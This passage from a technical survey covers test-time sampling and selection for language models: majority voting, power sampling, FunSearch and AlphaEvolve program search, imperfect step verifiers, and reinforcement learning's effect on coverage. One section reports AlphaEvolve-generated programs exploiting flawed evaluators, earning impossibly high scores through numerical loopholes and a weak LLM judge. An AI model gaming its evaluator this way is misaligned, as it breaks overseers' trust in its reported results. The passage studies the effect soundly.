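The size of the majority predicted poorly whether the most common answer was right, so it was not a good way to choose which questions to vote on. Among the questions with the strongest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Both models were small and the questions were very hard for them, so stronger models may do better.

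Adding votes can also raise accuracy on a whole benchmark and then lower it, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) discusses. Accuracy on easy questions reaches nearly 100% after a few votes. On questions where a wrong answer is slightly more likely than the right one, accuracy takes hundreds of votes to fall to zero, so these losses come after the gains.

### Sharpening whole outputs

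Low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead sharpen the distribution over complete outputs, which is called power sampling. If p(x) is the model's probability for an output x, they try to sample x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, usually with α = 4.

Power sampling differs from using a temperature of 1/4. Suppose a model can produce four solutions to a problem, one that begins with algebra and has a probability of 40%, and three that begin with a diagram and have 20% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks an opening first, with weights of 0.4^4 for algebra and 0.6^4 for a diagram, so it produces the algebra solution only 16% of the time. Power sampling applies the fourth power to complete solutions instead. The algebra solution then has a weight of 0.4^4 against a total of three times 0.2^4 for the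 others, and comes up 84% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where an early step can look promising but lead only to improbable continuations.

Sampling from p(x)^α directly would require a sum over every possible output. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

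min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the chance that rewriting x produces x′. The q terms correct for the fact that some texts are easier to reach than others. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on MATH problems, a method that needs a verifier during training.

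| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered. But on MATH-500, low temperature alone gave 19 of the 25 points gained. Power sampling added the other 6, but it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and that total grows with the square of the output's length. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) calls this much computation prohibitive and proposes a method that needs less.

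Power sampling did less well in later tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried it on three newer or different base models. On MATH-500, it beat sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by only 2.4 to 3.5 points. On the harder AIME problems, where outputs are longer, it had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding, and reinforcement learning did much better. Power sampling also left 22% of AIME responses without a final answer, up from 12%.

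In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether power sampling works for the reason given. They found that with realistic amounts of computation, power samplers don't get close to the intended distribution and in effect search for high-probability outputs. A much simpler search did nearly as well. It generated 16 candidates in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 39.0% to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for a recent power sampler and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

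They also trained models to match the intended distribution much more closely. One model improved on both benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-7B began producing very short, useless answers. Every additional token lowers an output's total probability, so a distribution that strongly favors probable outputs also favors short ones. The usual samplers avoid this problem only because they don't sample accurately from the intended distribution.

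Power sampling can also make voting less accurate. If the three diagram solutions in the earlier example all reach the right answer and the algebra solution is wrong, a vote among ordinary samples favors the right answer by 60% to 40%. After power sampling, the wrong answer has 84% and wins. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of voting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

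### Right answers that are outranked

All these methods favor answers according to the model's own probabilities. Used mildly, they can make a right answer slightly more common even when a wrong one is more probable, as ten votes did in the table. But when they are applied strongly, they return the model's most probable token, complete output or final answer, so a right answer that is less probable than a wrong one almost never appears.

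Success here depends on the answer's rank, so its probability can be tiny. The earlier 100-step answer appears about three times in 10^16 samples at a temperature of 1. If the right step is always the most likely, greedy decoding gets all 100 steps right on the first try. A verifier that checks only complete answers would need an infeasible number of draws to find the same answer.

The reverse happens when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and a popular wrong answer has 50%. With a perfect verifier, 3,000 draws are enough to find the right answer 95% of the time. In a vote among the same 3,000 candidates, the right answer gets about three votes and the wrong one gets about 1,500. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong answer more than 60 billion times as likely as the right one, up from 500 times.

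Low temperature removes blunders that differ from player to player, but it also removes brilliant moves that hardly any of those players would find. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues don't present their chess result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

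## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where selected programs seed new ones

A search can also build on the outputs it selects. Google DeepMind's systems FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) put some of the best programs found so far into a language model's prompt, and the model writes new programs based on them. Both have found mathematical constructions better than any published before, including any in the training data, so these systems are the clearest test of whether selection can beat the best of that data.

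### How the loop works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch. A person first writes an evaluator, which runs a program and scores the result, and a simple starting program. The starting program is usually a fixed skeleton with one short function for the model to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

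1. It picks two programs from a database, favoring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labeled as versions 0 and 1. After them comes the heading of an empty version 2, and the model writes the missing code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs and scores it.
4. If the program crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid result, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise the program enters the database with its score.

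FunSearch kept its model fixed during the search and changed only the prompts. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code.

A search that always built on the single best program could get stuck on one that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore splits its database of programs into groups, called islands, that develop independently. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

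### The cap set record

A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where each point is a list of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there are around 3^1600 possibilities, far too many to try.

In FunSearch, the model wrote only the function that calculated each point's priority. The skeleton started with an empty set and kept adding the allowed point with the highest priority. The first version of the function gave every point the same priority. The search ended with one that produced 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

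The paper's results took on the order of a million samples. Success on this problem was rare, with only 4 of 140 runs reaching 512 points. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 105 runs (3/p, where p is the success rate per run).

A related problem, how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions, was easier, and every run beat the previous record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one winning program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then searched only for symmetric solutions. Together, these searches raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

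### Why selection in stages escapes the factor-N limit

Picking one of N samples can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. When each round builds on the winner of the last, this limit applies to every round separately, and the factors multiply. With k rounds of m draws, the final output can be up to

m^k

times as likely. Ten rounds of ten draws allow a factor of ten billion, while a single round with the same hundred draws allows only a factor of a hundred.

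In the earlier example of a 20-step answer, each step is right with probability 0.7, so about one complete draw in 1,250 succeeds. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model redraws only the wrong ones, each step takes 1/0.7 draws on average, and the whole answer takes 20/0.7, or about 29 step draws. Drawing 1,250 complete answers takes 25,000 step draws, so checking each step reduces the number of step draws almost 900-fold.

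In program search, each step is an improvement to the program. One of AlphaEvolve's best programs resulted from 15 successive changes. Suppose each change appears once in a hundred proposals. Finding the changes one at a time would then take about 1,500 proposals, while finding all 15 in a single proposal would take about 10^30.

This works only if the score rewards partial progress. If every program short of a new record scored zero, a program with three of the 15 changes would tie with a program that had none, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that theorem proving is outside FunSearch's scope for this reason. AlphaProof addressed the same problem by using a learned estimate of the remaining steps.

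People can often design a score that is more informative than pass or fail. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator fixed the number of spheres and added up the overlaps, so any reduction in the total was progress and a total of zero was a solution. If every arrangement with an overlap had counted as a failure, a near miss would have scored the same as a hopeless attempt.

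### When the checks on steps make mistakes

Small errors in checking steps can add up over a long answer. Suppose the verifier in the 20-step example accepts every correct step but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 98% of accepted steps are then correct, but only 65% of finished 20-step answers and 12% of 100-step answers are. If a perfect verifier checks the finished answers and the model starts again after each failure, the model must sample about 1,170 steps on average to get a correct 100-step answer, compared with 143 if every check is perfect. That is still feasible, but the number of restarts grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

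Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied how to avoid this growth. In their setting, a verifier scores each unfinished answer. For problems with right and wrong answers, the ideal score is the probability that the base model would finish that answer correctly. With ideal scores, the model can build a right answer step by step without starting over, but a method that never backtracks can go badly wrong when the scores are imperfect.

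One of their examples is a verifier that lags one step behind, so its score reflects everything except the newest step. It can't help choose that step, but one step later it can show whether the choice was bad. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the search undo steps. Their algorithm, VGB, randomly adds a step to an unfinished answer or deletes the last one. It adds a particular step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times the score of the longer answer, and it deletes the last step with probability proportional to the score of the current answer. This makes the search tend to back up when all the likely continuations score poorly compared with the current answer.

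VGB provably samples right answers in the correct proportions if every score is within a constant factor of the ideal one and the final check is exact. The computation then grows roughly as the cube of the answer's length, or the square with a modification, instead of exponentially. The experiments were small, on tasks such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a Python function. VGB generally matched the desired distribution better than forward-only methods, but mostly by using more computation.

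FunSearch's database also lets the search go back to older programs if the newest ones lead to no improvement, though without any such guarantee.

### What AlphaEvolve added

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) kept FunSearch's basic loop but used much stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. FunSearch improved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. Its prompts can also include instructions, test results and relevant papers.

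AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Better models and prompts probably account for much of this, but AlphaEvolve could also use far more computing per sample. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single program. On most of the mathematical problems, the programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. It could try millions of constructions in that time, so the number of language-model samples leaves out most of the search.

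AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. For 56 years, nobody had found a method that used fewer, worked for complex numbers and could be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimization program and changed how that program chose starting values, measured errors and added randomness. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved them, so a program could improve its score before setting a record. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact.

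Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that this result was useful. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he pointed out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method could need up to 144 multiplications for matrices of real numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this drawback the same year. According to the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, their variant doesn't need complex numbers and also takes 48 multiplications, which is still the best known count. But for very large matrices, theorists already had methods that need far fewer operations than applying either version repeatedly.

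Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

### The 67 problems, and what became of the records

Davis complained that Google DeepMind had described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records. Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues later reported on all 67 problems they tried, including the failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

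Some results also led to new proofs or constructions. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction wasn't the best possible, but it led Tao to a better one.

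Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

Later work has beaten several of its records. In the table, the minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The autocorrelation problem is to find how low the peak can be when a function is combined with a shifted, reversed copy of itself.

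| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.510 | 1.5032 | 1.5029 |
| Multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices (lower is better) | 49 | 48 | 48, without complex numbers |

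*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 604 spheres came from EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions and build on each other's. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) lists the successive records for minimum overlap. The autocorrelation record comes from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), whose system also trains the model during the search. On a second autocorrelation problem, where higher values are better, that system reached 0.959, short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

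*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied the loop to a new problem, how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. Its system was based on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

### How much the model and the search each contribute

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. One version put the original program in every prompt instead of the improved programs, so selection no longer happened in stages. Another used a single small model instead of a mixture of large and small ones. Both versions did significantly worse on matrix multiplication, and the first also did worse on kissing numbers.

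How much the model matters depends on the problem. On the first autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one whose output cost 30 times as much, and the cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's first result for packing 32 circles when run with each of three other models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini), without needing new prompts.

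It is less clear whether the loop beats plain sampling. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew 25,600 programs independently from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and kept the best. They then ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of samples.

| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
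| Best of 25,600 independent programs | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve with 25,600 programs | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| AlphaEvolve's later results | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

The loop did better on both autocorrelation problems, but on the minimum overlap problem, a single round of best-of-N beat OpenEvolve, the human record and AlphaEvolve. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing a response.

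A single round could do this well because each program had up to ten minutes to run its own optimization. The factor-N limit applies to the programs the model writes, but a common type of program can still find a construction that the model would almost never write out directly. A single round did much worse when the program itself was the answer. In a contest to write fast code for a graphics chip, the best of 25,600 programs took about 5,390 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

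*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system of this kind. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A second simple method, which put earlier programs in the prompt at random regardless of score, did so on six. On some problems, showing the model earlier programs may therefore matter more than choosing them carefully.

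A $20 search is a weak test of the loop's main advantage, that gains build up over many rounds. Results on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions suggest that a larger budget can matter a lot. The two simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but it also had more expert guidance, so the budget may not explain the whole difference.

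### Programs that exploited the evaluator

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was about a function's overlap with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimates wrong and earned impossibly high scores. They wrote that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, for which the integrals can be calculated exactly.

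Similar loopholes appeared elsewhere. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that tests only certain points misses any negative values between them. In other cases, the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, and programs exploited its mistakes.

Selection in stages makes such flaws more dangerous. A single round of a thousand samples would almost certainly miss a loophole that the base model hits once in a billion samples. But if a program that partly exploits the loophole scores slightly higher, the search keeps it and builds on it, just as it would with a real improvement.

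In mathematics, a more careful check of the final result can prevent a false record, so the main harm is a wasted search. In the kissing problem, for example, computer arithmetic leaves tiny apparent overlaps. Georgiev and colleagues required the total overlap to be almost zero and then proved that an exact solution exists nearby.

Random errors in the score can also make the search select the wrong programs. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that call a language model repeatedly to solve AIME problems. They scored each program on only three passes through the problems, so a program could win by luck. The winners' accuracy fell sharply on new problems, where all of them did worse than a simple majority vote.

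### How much human knowledge the set-up contains

One objection is that people did much of the work. They chose problems that a program can score, wrote the evaluators and often supplied ideas. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve first set records and advised on how to formulate them.

Georgiev and colleagues show how much this help can matter. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record alone, but it did after they gave it code for a known type of construction. On another problem, it found much smaller sets once they told it that such sets existed, without explaining how to build them. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

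AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound on one problem in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method they tested, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482 for $20. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

This objection is strong against the claim that the model made these discoveries alone, but much weaker against the narrower claim that selection can beat the best of the training data. An evaluator can detect a better construction without containing one, and the experts who wrote the hints didn't have the record-breaking answers either. Some records may have been easy to beat because few people had tried. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.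 A new record can also be a small improvement. In 11 dimensions, the proven upper limit on the kissing number is 868, so raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 closed less than half a percent of the gap.

More recent systems also help reformulate problems. Yang and colleagues used Qiushi Engine, a system of several AI agents, to find new lower bounds on the kissing number in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55. They report that the system did the searches, mathematical analysis and checks, and that it changed how it represented the problem when a search stalled. In 25 dimensions, it started from a published arrangement of 197,579 spheres and moved a layer of 552 of them together, which made room for one more.

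## Training on the selected outputs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve put selected programs into new prompts but left the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model on outputs that a verifier accepts, so that the model produces similar outputs more often. Some of the benefit then carries over to new problems, where there may be no verifier.

### From filtered samples to reinforcement learning

The simplest method adds a training step to ordinary sampling and filtering. The model writes several solutions to each of many problems, a verifier removes those with wrong final answers, and developers train the model to imitate the rest. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. STaR (2022) is an early example. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods can waste samples because they discard every failed attempt.

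To see why repetition helps, suppose that scores are continuous and that training makes the model reproduce the selected outputs exactly. If a share F of the base model's outputs score below some level, the best of m draws scores below it with probability F^m. After training, that is the probability for a single output, and the best of m new draws scores below the level with probability (F^m)^m. After k rounds, a single output is as good as the best of

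m^k

draws from the base model. Three rounds with ten draws per problem are therefore worth 1,000 draws.

In this idealized case, training greatly reduces the amount of sampling needed but produces nothing that more sampling from the base model would not produce. Real training can differ because the model uses the same network for every problem, so training on solved problems also changes its chances on unsolved ones, for better or worse.

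Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works in smaller steps. The model writes a group of candidates for one problem, and an automatic verifier gives each correct candidate a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the correct candidates slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 (2024) was among the first large-scale uses of this method for reasoning.

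A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each candidate the weight

(r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the candidate's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight candidates is right, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, the weights are 1 and −1, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

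Some versions leave out the division by σ. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total weight on the right candidates is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of candidates that are right. The wrong candidates get the same total weight with the opposite sign. Problems that the model solves half the time therefore have the most influence, and problems that it always or never solves have none.

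### Better with one attempt, worse with many

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this by measuring the coverage of open models before and after training, using 128 to 1,024 samples per problem. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

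The mathematics experiments compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six benchmarks. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the largest base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. The results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics questions with pictures.

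The curves can cross this way if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model's coverage is about 96% and the trained model's is 50%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of change for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with no successes at all.

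They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table gives its results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
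| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained and base models were nearly tied at 256 samples. Yue and colleagues found similar results with five other training algorithms. On MATH-500, all six trained models had slightly higher coverage than the base model, and on Omni-MATH they ranged from 2.1 points below it to 0.6 above. The loss of coverage became clear only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the Omni-MATH score rose by 3.2 points with one sample and fell by 4.4 points with 256.

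With many samples, lucky guesses could favor the base model because its answers are more varied. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25.

For the 2024 AIME, they removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answers without any reasoning. Among the problems each model rarely solved, they found valid solutions to five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and to four of six for the trained model. These checks suggest that guessing doesn't explain why the base models overtook the trained ones. But the checks cover few problems and don't include Minerva, where the nine-point gap appeared.

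The programming results are better evidence, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues report that, in one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 solved by both. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models' answers was already present in the base models. Because a base model gives almost every string some probability, this claim is informative mainly if it means that the base model can find the same solutions within a practical number of samples. That holds for nearly all the problems they list, but the trained model solved one programming problem that the base model didn't. They also found that the base model gives the trained model's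 solutions high per-token probabilities, but they tested this on only two AIME problems.

The trained model is clearly better for someone with one attempt and no verifier, regardless of where its success came from. Someone with a reliable verifier and enough computing power for hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model. The results also suggest that training could be much better. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the best of the six algorithms reached 28% with one sample after the shorter training, while the base model reached 69% with 256 samples.

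### Why training can reduce coverage

Right answers to a problem tend to resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming and found that weighting successes more heavily than failures quickly made the outputs less varied. Weighting failures more heavily kept the outputs varied and sped up early learning, but coverage with 100 samples still fell later. They trace this fall to parameter changes that became concentrated in a single direction, which limited what the model could still learn.

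Their own method adjusts these weights during training, according to how varied the outputs are and how often the model succeeds. On LiveCodeBench, it outperformed GRPO at every number of samples they tested. The loss of coverage may therefore depend partly on the training algorithm.

GRPO also favors whichever correct approach is already common. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that it gives every correct candidate in a group the same weight. If four of seven correct candidates use one approach, two use another and one uses a third, the most common approach gets 57% of the credit and the rarest gets 14%. The common approach then becomes even more common in the next group, and the rare one may disappear, even if it is the only approach that works on some harder problem.

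Their remedy is to group correct candidates by signs of the method used, such as substitution or splitting into cases, and give rare groups more credit. In the example, the most common approach would get 38% of the credit and the rarest 29%, before adjustments for stability. They tested this with up to 256 samples on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Coverage improved over GRPO, especially with many samples. However, grading checked only final answers, so more varied guessing could explain some of the improvement.

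Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. This improved its coverage slightly, but the base model still did better, so less random sampling doesn't fully explain the loss of coverage.

### The problems that training fixed

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that a model solved only after training. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave wrong answers to 29 GSM8K problems that it answered correctly after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved each of the 29 at least once.

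| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's coverage of the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

This supports the view that training mostly makes existing successes more likely, but it is a weak test. A single failure with greedy decoding doesn't show that the base model can't solve a problem, and on average the base model solved these problems in almost a quarter of its attempts. Problems it had failed hundreds of times would have been a better test of whether training adds anything new. Du and colleagues also report no check for lucky guesses, although the GSM8K solutions that Yue and colleagues read suggest that guesses are uncommon on this benchmark.

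Some of the improvement from training comes from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. In another experiment, Du and colleagues used a verifier that accepted a right answer only if the model marked it in the required way. A short training run raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy under this rule from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they scored answers regardless of formatting, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the measured gain came from correctly marking answers that the model could already work out.

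Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. They raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 40% to 75%, close to the 76% it reached after training. On the harder MATH-500, however, examples raised accuracy only from 36% to 45%, while training raised it to 61%. Longer training also improved more than formatting, since accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 additional steps.

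### Problems with no successes

If every candidate in a group fails, every reward is zero and so is the group's average. GRPO then gives every candidate a weight of zero, so the problem has no effect on the model. The problem has no effect under filtering either, because no solution is left to imitate.

For a problem with success rate p, the chance that a group of G candidates contains both a success and a failure is

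1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight candidates, this probability is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 7.7% when p is 0.01 and 0.8% when p is 0.001. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts is therefore useful in fewer than one group in a hundred, even though the model could learn the most from such problems.

One solution is a curriculum, which chooses training problems to suit what the model can currently solve. AlphaProof, for example, practiced on easier variants of a theorem until it could prove the theorem itself. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with help from another model. They repeated the following steps three times:

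1. They drew 256 samples for each training problem, did this three times, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved, had a teacher model write detailed solutions, and trained the model to imitate them.
3. They ran GRPO on a chosen range of difficulty. The range usually included enough solvable problems to keep most groups from failing completely.

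The teacher's solutions only need to raise the success rate on a problem from zero to something small. GRPO can then sample an occasional correct solution and make correct solutions more common.

Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. With 256 samples per problem, the curriculum raised average coverage by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed it, and the trained models solved 226 of these.

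Some of the 226 may have been due to chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so a second run of the base models would probably have solved some of them. The net change is more informative, because the trained models also miss some problems by chance. The total number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350. However, one base-model count looks wrong. Cai and colleagues give 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's coverage figures imply 53. Without that model, the total fell from 452 to 312.

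Lucky guesses are a bigger concern, and Cai and colleagues report no check for them. AIME problems have only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 different guesses would cover about a quarter of the problems. Several of the base models covered less than that. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B covered only 10% of the 2025 AIME, even though it had already been trained to reason at length. Such low scores suggest that many outputs ended without a usable answer. If so, a model could gain coverage just by finishing its answers more often. Guessing is less likely to explain the result on MATH-500, where Llama's coverage rose from 73.6% to 88.0%.

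Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions, called distillation, raised coverage at every number of samples they tested. Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with far fewer such solutions, between 60 and 103 per model in total, but did not report results for training on the solutions alone. Their study therefore shows that the combination can extend what a model solves, but not that reinforcement learning can do this alone.

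Cai and colleagues got mixed results from ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no teacher. It lowered Llama's coverage on all three benchmarks, by 10 to 18 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's on all three, from 12% to 37% on the 2025 AIME, for example. The average change was a loss of half a point, but the models differed so much that a result for one may not hold for another. They also cite work reporting that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves.

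AlphaProof provides stronger evidence that training can add ability, because Lean doesn't accept lucky guesses. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions of its network could not match the fully trained one, even with far more search. AlphaProof was also trained on a far larger scale than the models in these experiments, on both simple and difficult statements. The models that Yue, Cai and Du tested had at most 32 billion parameters and much shorter training, so their results may be weak evidence of what the largest training runs achieve.

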